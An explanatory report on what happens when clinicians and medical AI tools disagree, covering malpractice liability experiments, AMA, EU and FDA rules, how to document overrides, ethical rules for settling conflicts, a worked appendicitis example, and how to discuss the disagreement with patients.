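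The timing of deferral also matters more with agents. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, notes that an agent's error could seriously harm a patient before a clinician can intervene. A mammogram can wait a day for another reader, but an agent that adjusts a drug dose has to hand over the case before it acts. It therefore needs a deferral threshold for each step as well as for the final result.

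### What evidence would decide between them?

Both sides could accept the same experiment, run separately for each task. Researchers would randomly assign consecutive patients to AI alone, to AI with a physician who can overrule it, or to AI that hands selected cases to a physician under a deferral rule fixed in advance. They would then compare the patients' outcomes. If patients did best with AI alone, and no group of cases did better under a physician, Emanuel and his co-authors would be right about that task. If patients did best under the deferral rule, the hospital would know which cases to send to its physicians.

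The records of overrides would be nearly as useful as the main result. Researchers would need the physician's answer before seeing the advice, the AI's answer and its confidence, the final decision, and a reference-standard result for every patient, including those whom both the physician and the AI considered healthy. Without reference-standard results for everyone, the trial would have the same gap that PRAIM has for its rejected alerts.

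Such trials would have to be very large where dangerous errors are rare. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations that the AI had rated normal. At that rate, a trial that let the AI clear 10,000 such examinations by itself would include about two such cancers, too few to distinguish a safe tool from one that misses twice as many.

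## Who is blamed when a clinician overrides or follows the AI?

Mock jurors blame a radiologist more for missing a disease that the AI caught than for missing it without AI. They tend to be more lenient when a doctor followed AI advice that proved wrong. This gives doctors a reason to follow the AI, or to order another test, even when they think the AI is wrong. Courts have decided few such cases, so nobody knows yet whether real juries would respond the same way.

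### The standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. Conflicts with an AI tool mostly raise the question of breach. To prove a breach, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care. A wrong diagnosis alone is not enough, because careful doctors also make mistakes.

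*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes two versions of the standard of care. The traditional version is based on custom and requires a doctor to use the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some American jurisdictions now ask instead what a reasonable physician would have done. The difference could matter when a doctor ignores an AI tool. Under the custom standard, that decision is hard to criticize until most doctors use the tool, whereas a reasonable physician would consider the tool's warning even if few hospitals had the software.

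Countries also differ in who applies the standard. In the United States, a lay jury usually weighs the testimony of experts hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

Courts have set few precedents on AI advice, as Bettelheim (2026) notes in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. This is partly because most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, and partly because lawsuits lag behind technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuits over missed findings came more than 10 years after ultrasound was introduced, 8 years after CT and 4 years after MRI.

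Contracts can also protect a developer from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The outcome gives little guidance on when a doctor should override such a tool. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts elsewhere are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

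### When the AI caught what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who contradicts an AI tool. According to 2 Minute Medicine, their study in NEJM AI included 1,334 US adults. Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then answered only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

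The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI either missed the abnormality too or detected it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
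|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI also found no bleed, and its error rate was given | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

Compared with having no AI, the AI's flag therefore raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points, while its agreement with the radiologist lowered that share by only about 6. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it.

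Some of this extra blame is reasonable. The flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again, and an abnormality that software can detect may have been one of the easier ones to see. But the strength of that warning depends on how often the tool's flags are right. In the hypothetical screening clinic where only 8% of flags were right, a radiologist who dismissed a flag would usually have been correct, but a jury hears only about a case in which the radiologist was wrong.

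Jurors also know how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality, it can become so obvious that jurors struggle to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI mark on the original image would probably strengthen this hindsight bias, because it shows that the AI detected the abnormality in time.

Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. Those in the third row learned the false omission rate, which is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Participants who knew how often the AI erred were also more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume AI "gets everything perfect".

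When a radiologist dismisses a flag, the strength of this defence depends on what share of the tool's flags are false alarms. A share as high as 92% would support the radiologist, but one as low as 5% would help the patient's case before a jury.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues next tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the experiment, published in Nature Health. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the doctors want to rule out a brain bleed before giving a clot-dissolving drug. The AI correctly flags the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The drug worsens the bleeding, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

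Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, knowing about the AI's flag. The other 140 read that the radiologist had interpreted it without the AI and then again after seeing the flag, with the same conclusion. In the single-reading group, 106 participants (75%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 (53%) in the double-reading group. AJMC's opening summary reverses this result, but the counts are clear. They imply a difference of 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

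The double reading reduced blame to about the level found in the earlier study when there was no AI. The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions, so participants were presumably giving credit for effort. That is consistent with the law, which judges care rather than results. However, the radiologist in the second version both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. A version with two readings after the flag would show which of these mattered to jurors.

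A second reading also doesn't prove that the radiologist took the flag seriously, since someone can be careless both times. The earlier trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear overall difference in diagnostic scores between consulting an AI before answering and consulting it after. A hospital that adopts double reading may therefore gain more legal protection than accuracy, and each scan will take longer.

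### When the doctor follows wrong advice

The brain-bleed study included one such case, because the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed in some versions. But a radiologist who agrees with an AI tool may have reached the same conclusion independently. Tobia and colleagues used scenarios in which a doctor explicitly accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

In a March 2020 study, about 2,000 US adults judged the treatment of a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI tool that the hospital used routinely recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

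Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. They told participants that the treatment had caused the harm, so only the doctor's conduct was in question. The table arranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received:

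| Average rating (higher means less blame) | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, which must be 6.07 on a 7-point scale.)

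In both American samples, a doctor received less blame for the same dose if the AI had recommended it. In 2020 the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Following the AI therefore protected the doctor more than following standard practice did. Legal scholars had instead predicted that doctors who accepted unusual AI advice would risk being sued.

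The American pattern has lasted, as Tacconelli and colleagues conclude, but the benefit of the AI's support fell to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Among German adults, the AI's support made little difference when the dose was unusual (0.07 points). Among German physicians, it made the most difference when the dose was unusual (0.76 points), and they judged the unusual dose as leniently as the standard one if the AI had recommended it.

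Doctors who follow bad AI advice can still be blamed. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They explain that people see the doctor as in control of the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

### How well do these experiments predict verdicts?

These results are better evidence of which side jurors would sympathize with than of how a trial would end. Bernstein and colleagues' participants answered alone after reading a short description. Real jurors see the scan, hear experts disagree about it, and then argue with one another. An expert could explain the false alarm rate or show that the bleed was easy to see.

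The patient's chance of winning also differs from the share of individuals who side with the patient. Suppose that 12 jurors vote independently and the patient needs nine votes, as in a civil trial in California. If each juror has a 56% chance of siding with the patient, the patient will get nine votes about 15% of the time. If each has a 73% chance, this rises to about 59%. The AI's flag would then change the patient's chance of winning by about 44 points, much more than the 17-point change for each juror. Real jurors influence one another, so this calculation can't predict actual verdicts.

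The wording of the question also matters. Participants in the brain-bleed study answered yes or no about a missed finding, and most found the radiologist at fault even without AI. Participants in the chemotherapy experiments rated a choice of dose on a scale of agreement, and nearly all the average ratings were on the "reasonable" side.

Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of their American participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks, but a court cannot exclude jurors this way. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of theirs, but got similar results when they included everyone.

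Finally, these studies start from a patient who has already been harmed. A doctor deciding what to do has to consider how likely harm is as well. Suppose, for illustration, that either mistake would harm the patient equally and always lead to a lawsuit. The doctor loses 73% of cases after rejecting correct advice and 50% after following wrong advice:

risk after rejecting = chance the AI is right × 73%

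risk after following = chance the AI is wrong × 50%

If the AI has a 30% chance of being right, the doctor's legal risk is 22% for rejecting its advice and 35% for following it, so rejecting it is both legally safer and better for the patient. The two risks are equal when the AI has a 41% chance of being right. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore distort the decision only when that chance is between 41% and 50%, because following the advice is then legally safer but rejecting it is still slightly better for the patient. The doctor is nearly undecided in that range anyway.

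### Defensive medicine

The distortion is much larger when following the AI means ordering another test, because doctors are rarely sued over an unnecessary scan but may be sued over a missed cancer. Bernstein fears that defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves legally, will increase as AI tools flag more abnormalities.

Suppose an AI tool flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist considers normal, 10 of the patients have cancer, and missing a cancer is 50 times as bad for a patient as an unnecessary follow-up. Following up every flag would cause 990 units of harm and prevent 500 (10 × 50), so the radiologist should not do it. But if fear of a lawsuit leads the radiologist to treat a miss as 200 times as bad, ordering all 1,000 follow-ups looks worthwhile, and the 990 patients without cancer bear the cost and anxiety.

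*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful AI result, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

Legal pressure could also do some good. The dermatologists and endoscopists in earlier experiments rejected too much correct advice, and the Kenyan clinical officers often failed to act fully on valid alerts. Fear of blame might have made them look again. But that fear applies to every flag, including false alarms, so it cannot help clinicians tell good advice from bad. In the mock-jury studies, only information about error rates gave jurors a reason to make that distinction.

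### What the AMA wants

On 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who reject AI advice or decide against using an AI tool at all, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would also protect doctors who use a tool as intended, and would place liability for defective products on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor. Hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

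The policy is a lobbying position and does not change the law. If enacted, it would remove the penalty that Bernstein and colleagues measured, but its literal wording leaves a gap. In their brain-bleed case, the AI worked and the radiologist ignored it. The vendor would owe nothing because the product was not defective, and the policy would protect the radiologist for declining the advice. Unless the hospital was at fault, the injured patient might have no one to claim compensation from. Protecting only doctors who can show that they examined the flagged area would narrow this gap and still give doctors a reason to take flags seriously.

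The AMA has also proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that this framework targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that can make a customer pay a vendor's legal costs. Kallur summarizes the AMA's separate framework for agentic AI, which advises providers to base each party's accountability on its control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. That framework also recommends that clinicians evaluate an AI system's uncertainty before using it. A doctor who never sees a tool's error rate knows little about its risks, which is an argument for making vendors disclose error rates.

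### What EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. High-risk systems include most diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device. The design must also allow overseers to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, called automation bias in the article.

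These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to software for emergency triage, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that may reduce it. The Act does not require a confidence signal for each patient, so a hospital could comply without showing any warning on the screen. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the AI-trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial still did worse when the advice contained errors. A right to override also does little for a doctor who expects to be blamed for using it. Article 14 does not settle who compensates a patient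 after an override goes wrong.

Under US federal law, independent review also affects which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Software that advises health professionals can be exempt if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so the tools in the mock-jury cases would count as devices no matter how well they explained their results.

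The FDA's guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised January 2026), recommends that developers explain the software's logic and underlying data, and tell users when a patient's information is missing or unusual. These disclosures would reveal some of the reasons for uncertainty, but a developer can follow the guidance without giving a calibrated probability. The revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption is hard to apply to language models because the reasons they write may not reflect how they reached their answers.

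Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach, while hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. California has already passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

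### What to record after an override

No rule described here sets out how to record an override, but the experiments suggest that a useful record would preserve the AI output exactly as the doctor saw it, with the software version and any confidence signal. It would also include the doctor's own assessment and whether they made it before or after seeing the output. A time-stamped first reading is the simplest proof of the double reading that mock jurors favoured.

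The reason for the override should be specific to the patient. "Clinical judgement" would not help a colleague, an expert witness or a jury. For a flagged brain scan, a radiologist might write:

> The AI flagged a possible bleed in the left temporal lobe with low confidence. I had found no bleed before seeing its result. I re-examined the marked area on thin slices. The bright spot is a calcification, unchanged from the 2023 scan. A second radiologist agrees. I recommend repeating the scan if symptoms worsen.

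This note takes less than a minute to read, and the next doctor can see from it what to check if the radiologist was wrong. It also shows that the radiologist knew about the older scan, which the AI may not have. If the decision depends on the patient's wishes, the note should also record what the patient heard about the conflict and what they chose.

Alongside these notes, the hospital should keep its own record of how often the tool is wrong about the type of finding in dispute. If 180 of the last 200 flags that radiologists dismissed proved to be false alarms, an expert can explain to a jury why a careful radiologist might dismiss another. To measure this, the hospital has to follow up dismissed flags and also record the cases in which doctors followed the AI, because notes on overrides alone would omit the mistakes doctors made by following it.

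Some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A hospital might prefer to delete them, since a patient could use a stored flag as evidence in a lawsuit. But deletion would also destroy the evidence that most flags were wrong, and the hospital could not learn which overrides were mistakes. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* describes an experiment that varied whether AI results stayed in the patient's file. Its participants knew they faced no real legal consequences, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they expected a lawyer to read the file.

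## How should a clinician settle a conflict about one patient?

Ethicists have proposed three rules for when a clinician and an AI tool disagree: the clinician should defer to the tool if it is more accurate, may overrule it, or should ask another doctor. Each rule works for some conflicts but not others. It is usually better for the clinician to work out what the conflict is about, because a test, a missing piece of information or a conversation with the patient may then settle it. This advice is based more on argument than on trials.

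### Three rules and one patient

Pozzi and colleagues test the three rules on the patient with the small lung clot. Their hypothetical AI tool recommends a full dose of blood thinner, but the doctor prefers close monitoring.

The argument for deferring to an AI is simplest when the AI is clearly better than the doctor. Bjerring and Busch (2021), whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, hold that a doctor who wants the most accurate belief should then adopt the AI's verdict, although they worry that this would harm patient-centred care. Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an AI tool that classify a skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. They think the dermatologist can still reasonably defer, because developers have probably trained and tested the tool on the opinions of several experts.

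For the clot patient, deferring to the tool means giving the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues object that the tool draws on how similar patients fared, while the doctor has seen that this patient is stable and heard about the fear of another bleed. That is a good reason not to defer here, but it doesn't refute Bjerring and Busch, whose argument concerns an AI that is superior to the doctor. The tool in this case only performs about as well as clinicians do. A better objection is that accuracy cannot settle whether to accept a greater risk of clotting or of bleeding. Deferring to a more accurate tool would be much easier to justify if the dispute were over whether the scan shows a clot.

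Official guidance mostly favours the clinician. Pozzi and colleagues cite the AMA, the World Health Organization and the EU AI Act as supporting a human's ability to override the AI, but they complain that such guidance leaves open when to do so. The doctor could ignore the recommendation for the clot patient and miss a useful compromise, such as a short course of blood thinner. To show that overruling a computer can do harm, they cite a 2015 roller-coaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a safety system. They concede that similar harm from medical AI is poorly documented. The experiments in which dermatologists and endoscopists rejected correct advice are more relevant, though they did not measure harm to patients.

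A compromise between the doctor's plan and the AI's is not necessarily safer. A short course of blood thinner can still cause a bleed, and the patient may not need it. If the doctor withheld it because of the earlier bleed, the AI's recommendation is a reason to change the plan only if it reflects something the doctor overlooked. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who adjusted the AI's plan by one step did well partly because good treatments happened to be close to the recommended one.

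Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement" that requires another physician's opinion when an AI diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge. They argue that two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a physician and an AI tool cannot do. Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule from diagnosis to treatment and object that it could delay care for the clot. They add that the additional physician might suggest yet another treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug.

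The objection about delay is weak for this patient, who is stable and whose doctor proposes no drug. A phone call to a specialist would take minutes. A more serious objection is that the rule does not cover cases in which the doctor and AI agree on a wrong answer, which may make the doctor more certain of the mistake. But a hospital cannot get a second opinion on every patient. In the invented clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, agreement was also far more informative than conflict, so it is sensible to seek second opinions when the doctor and AI disagree.

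### Why the type of conflict matters

Pozzi and colleagues object mainly that all three rules settle the conflict by deciding whose judgement has authority, when the right response depends on why the doctor and the AI tool disagree. The doctor may have evidence that the tool lacks, or the reverse. Both may use the same evidence but give it different weight. Their recommendations may also guard against different harms, as with the clot and the bleed. The doctor can respond by looking for more evidence, repeating a test, adjusting a dose or asking what the patient wants.

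The AI's role matters too. Software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs may be able to give a final answer by itself, but Pozzi and colleagues regard such tools as exceptions. They think most AI output is one piece of evidence among several.

They conclude that a standard protocol for all conflicts would be undesirable, because both sides can be partly right and both can be wrong. This is a good argument against any rule that decides in advance which side to follow. It is less convincing against a routine, since a tired doctor is unlikely to work out the type of conflict from scratch. A fixed list of questions can include the distinctions they care about without dictating the answer.

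In their account of a roundtable held in Oxford in May 2025, Pozzi and Jongsma ask which conflicts need to be resolved. One reasonable answer is those in which the two opinions lead to different actions. If a doctor and an AI tool name different viruses but both recommend rest at home, the doctor doesn't need to settle which virus it is. Pozzi and Jongsma give the harder example of admission to intensive care. That decision can depend on the patient's consent and the number of free beds as well as the prognosis, so an accurate forecast of survival would resolve only part of the conflict.

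### Simulated conflicts in York

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes how clinicians reacted to such conflicts in simulated consultations. Experienced British clinicians each saw three patients, played by actors, and had to decide either whether to start insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers faked the AI output, showing some clinicians only relevant information, such as the risk that the womb would tear, and others a recommendation.

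Both the clinicians and the actors were concerned about what happens when the doctor and the AI disagree. One diabetes doctor felt "a bit bewildered" by a recommendation they disagreed with, and was less confident in the next consultation too. An obstetric clinician objected that the AI had not considered the patient's mental health or her trauma from her last delivery. These complaints call for different responses, because the diabetes doctor needed to know whether the recommendation was correct, while the obstetric clinician already knew what the AI had left out.

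Clinicians generally preferred to see information without a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues advise developers to supply only information until product liability law changes. They also advise clinicians not to treat an AI tool as a senior colleague, and want health organisations to issue explicit guidance on conflicts. They expect few AI outputs to be obviously wrong, so clinicians will more often disagree with advice that is defensible but not the best.

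These findings are about preferences and don't show that clinicians decide better without a recommendation. In the sepsis experiment, a single recommendation looked more promising than less directive formats. Removing the recommendation also doesn't remove every conflict, since a doctor may dispute the risk figure. But the doctor can then see that the dispute is about a fact rather than what the patient should do.

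### What professional bodies recommend

The American College of Radiology (2026) has approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The college asks practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI output and any disagreement with it. Some states may require this reporting by law. Practices may also track how often each radiologist overrides the AI, to find radiologists who need more training or tools that perform poorly. The college advises against storing AI output permanently unless a qualified user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process.

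In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends that departments track disagreement rates, assess the effect on patients and discuss AI errors at learning meetings. It also recommends training staff to recognize when to override an algorithm, ideally using simulated cases.

The Royal College of Radiologists' consultation draft *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* would have the AI analysis ready before a radiologist starts to read, but would let trainees hide the AI's marks until they have formed their own interpretation. The college wants to protect trainees from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one sees. Experienced radiologists could hide the marks too, and the mammography experiment by Dratsch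 and colleagues suggests that they might benefit, because even very experienced readers did much worse when the AI was wrong.

This guidance mainly helps a department learn from its conflicts. It has no procedure for deciding which opinion to act on tonight.

### An invented patient with suspected appendicitis

A 27-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with vomiting and pain in her lower right abdomen. The doctor thinks she has a stomach infection and plans to send her home. An AI tool estimates a 40% chance of appendicitis and recommends a CT scan. The figures in this example are invented.

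*Is the dispute about a fact, a threshold or the patient's goals?* It is mainly about a fact, whether she has appendicitis, which further tests can help establish. If the tool had estimated an 8% chance of appendicitis and still recommended a scan, the doctor might have accepted the estimate and questioned only whether it justified the radiation. If the doctor and the tool both favoured a scan but the patient refused, a more accurate estimate might not change her mind.

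*Did the AI have the same information?* The tool used her age, symptoms, temperature and blood tests. The doctor had not yet seen the blood tests, which show a raised white cell count. The tool had no record that two of her housemates are also vomiting, which makes an infection more likely. Nor did it have a record that she took ibuprofen before she arrived, which may have hidden a fever and so makes appendicitis harder to dismiss. Missing information can support the tool's advice as well as weaken it, so the doctor can't reject the advice merely because the tool lacked information.

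*Did either side see the other's opinion first?* The doctor wrote down a diagnosis before opening the tool's estimate, and the tool does not read the doctor's notes. Neither opinion therefore influenced the other, although both draw on the same symptoms. If the doctor had typed "probable stomach infection" into a chatbot and it had agreed, its agreement would have been much weaker evidence for the diagnosis.

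*Has the hospital tested the tool on such patients, and are its percentages accurate here?* Of 120 earlier patients with scores around 40%, only 24 had appendicitis, so a score of 40% means a risk of about 20% at this hospital. Doctors had judged appendicitis unlikely in 40 of the 120 before seeing the score, and 4 of those 40 had it. A reasonable estimate of this patient's risk is therefore 10%, though with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 24%. Without these records, the doctor would know only that her score was high, and would have to rely more on further tests.

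*How bad is each error?* Suppose that sending her home with appendicitis is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary CT scan. The doctor should then investigate further if the chance of appendicitis is above about 5%. Suppose also that delaying a needed operation is twice as bad as performing an unnecessary one. The threshold for operating is then about 33%. If the chance is 10%, the doctor should investigate further before sending her home or operating, and can do so without first resolving the conflict with the tool's diagnosis.

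*Could a low-risk test or another reader settle the conflict?* An ultrasound scan involves no radiation. If it detects 80% of appendicitis cases and is negative in 90% of patients without appendicitis, a negative result lowers her chance of appendicitis from 10% to 2.4%, and a positive result raises it to 47%. After a negative result she could go home, with instructions to return if the pain gets worse. After a positive result the doctor would call a surgeon.

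If the ultrasound doesn't show the appendix clearly, a surgeon could examine her, preferably before hearing either opinion, or she could have the CT scan. The uncertainty in the 10% estimate also matters. If her chance was really 24%, a negative ultrasound would lower it to 6.6%, which is still high enough to justify another examination before she goes home.

The clinician could have deferred to the tool and ordered an immediate CT scan, or overruled it and sent the patient home untested. A second doctor might have improved the estimate, but would probably have wanted the ultrasound too.

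### When there is less time, or more

The same conflict calls for different actions depending on how quickly she could come to harm:

| Situation | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|
| Mild pain for a week, now improving | Repeat the examination and blood tests within a day or two |
| Stable, with an ultrasound available tonight | Use the scan to decide |
| Stable, but no scanner until morning and a two-hour journey home | Keep her overnight and examine her every few hours |
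| Rigid abdomen and falling blood pressure | Call a surgeon and begin emergency treatment at once |

In the last situation, the patient is in obvious danger, and emergency treatment is justified whether the cause is her appendix or something else. The doctor should not spend time finding out why the tool disagreed.

Acting on the more dangerous possibility works less well when both actions are dangerous. If the clot patient suddenly deteriorated, a strong clot-dissolving drug could save the patient's life or cause a fatal bleed. Even then, a quick bedside test and a call to a specialist would be worth a few minutes. If there were no time for either, the doctor at the bedside would have to decide, because they can see how the patient is changing and the tool may not have the latest information.

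### Which questions have evidence behind them?

None of the trials described here tested the six questions together. The support for each one varies:

| Question | Support |
|---|---|
| Fact, threshold or goals? | Argument only |
| Same information? | Indirect experimental evidence: seeing the clinical history made radiologists more accurate |
| Separate opinions? | Mixed: language models repeated clinicians' errors, but a randomized trial found no clear overall benefit when doctors answered first |
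| Tested and calibrated here? | Indirect: tools became less reliable at new sites, and confidence signals helped doctors in one small trial |
| Cost of each error? | Argument: the threshold follows mathematically once someone has judged the costs |
| Test or another reader? | Non-randomized evidence from breast screening, where further review after AI alerts found cancers |

Sorting conflicts by type has the weakest support of these steps, although Pozzi and colleagues consider it essential. It should be easy to test. Researchers could give doctors the same set of conflicts, ask half the doctors to state what each dispute was about before deciding, and compare the decisions with a reference standard. For disputes about goals, they would have to ask patients whether the decision reflected what they wanted.

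### What should the doctor tell the patient?

Patients often think less of a doctor when an AI disagrees. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, 1,606 US adults imagined having had a lung cancer scan. Some read that the radiologist recommended another scan in six months, while the AI recommended further tests immediately. Of this group, 48% chose to follow the radiologist, compared with 63% of those who read only a radiologist's recommendation. They also rated the radiologist lower, at an average of 6.82 out of 10 compared with 7.45.

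Radiologists who recommended more testing than the AI faced no such penalty. Patients' reactions may therefore push doctors towards extra tests, as fear of a lawsuit does. But the participants' caution was reasonable. The AI had put the risk of cancer at 5–15% and the radiologist at 1–2%, and a patient might want more testing in case the AI was right.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, tested a conversation instead of a written result. A language model played a doctor called Alex, who held a stress-management session with each of 135 participants and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. An AI assistant then agreed or disagreed with Alex. Disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty, which in turn reduced their trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier. (Penn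 State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, a press release, links laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's own abstract is probably more reliable.)

A patient who sees more uncertainty after a disagreement may have understood the situation correctly. The loss of trust is a problem only if it leads the patient to reject good advice. This experiment also used a simulated doctor and a low-stakes recommendation. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients who had consulted AI tools themselves rarely sided with the AI when it disagreed with their doctor. Most asked for clarification, reinterpreted the AI's answer based on the doctor's explanation, or saw another doctor.

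Just mentioning AI can lower people's opinion of a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment with 1,276 adults, participants rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even when the AI only did administrative work. The differences were small, and the lung-scan participants rated the radiologist no lower when an AI tool agreed than when there was no AI.

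How the doctor uses the AI can also affect patients' trust. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the German public to imagine eye consultations. In their first experiment, with 489 people, trust averaged 5.00 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features in the images. A second experiment, with 570 people, found no such gap when the doctor had assessed the images before looking at the AI output. Participants in the first experiment weren't told whether the AI agreed with the doctor, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to conflicts. Still, a doctor who formed an opinion before looking at the AI output has good reason to tell the patient so.

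Lawton and colleagues would let the clinician decide whether to tell the patient about a conflict, partly because the news could worry the patient. That makes sense for an alert that the doctor has already checked and ruled out. It is harder to defend when the patient has to choose between the disputed options, because the conflict is then relevant to the choice. The American College of Radiology asks practices to consider whether patients can see AI output directly. A patient who discovers the conflict in an online record may well lose more trust than one whose doctor mentioned it in the consultation.

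The researchers behind the simulated doctor suggest some wording. Chen told Penn State that a doctor could say that one of the tools had highlighted a few points worth exploring. This is tactful, but it conceals that the tool disagreed. Her co-author S. Shyam Sundar recommends explaining why the AI might differ, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient is from elsewhere. The experiment did not compare these approaches. A more open version for the patient with abdominal pain might be:

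> I examined you before I looked at the software's estimate, and I think you have a stomach infection. The software's estimate of the chance of appendicitis is higher than mine. It doesn't account for your housemates being ill, but it used a blood result I hadn't seen. I'd like you to have an ultrasound tonight to help us decide. Would you be happy to stay for that?

If she would rather go home without the scan, the doctor can explain what might happen if she has appendicitis, tell her which symptoms mean she must return at once, and arrange to examine her again in the morning.
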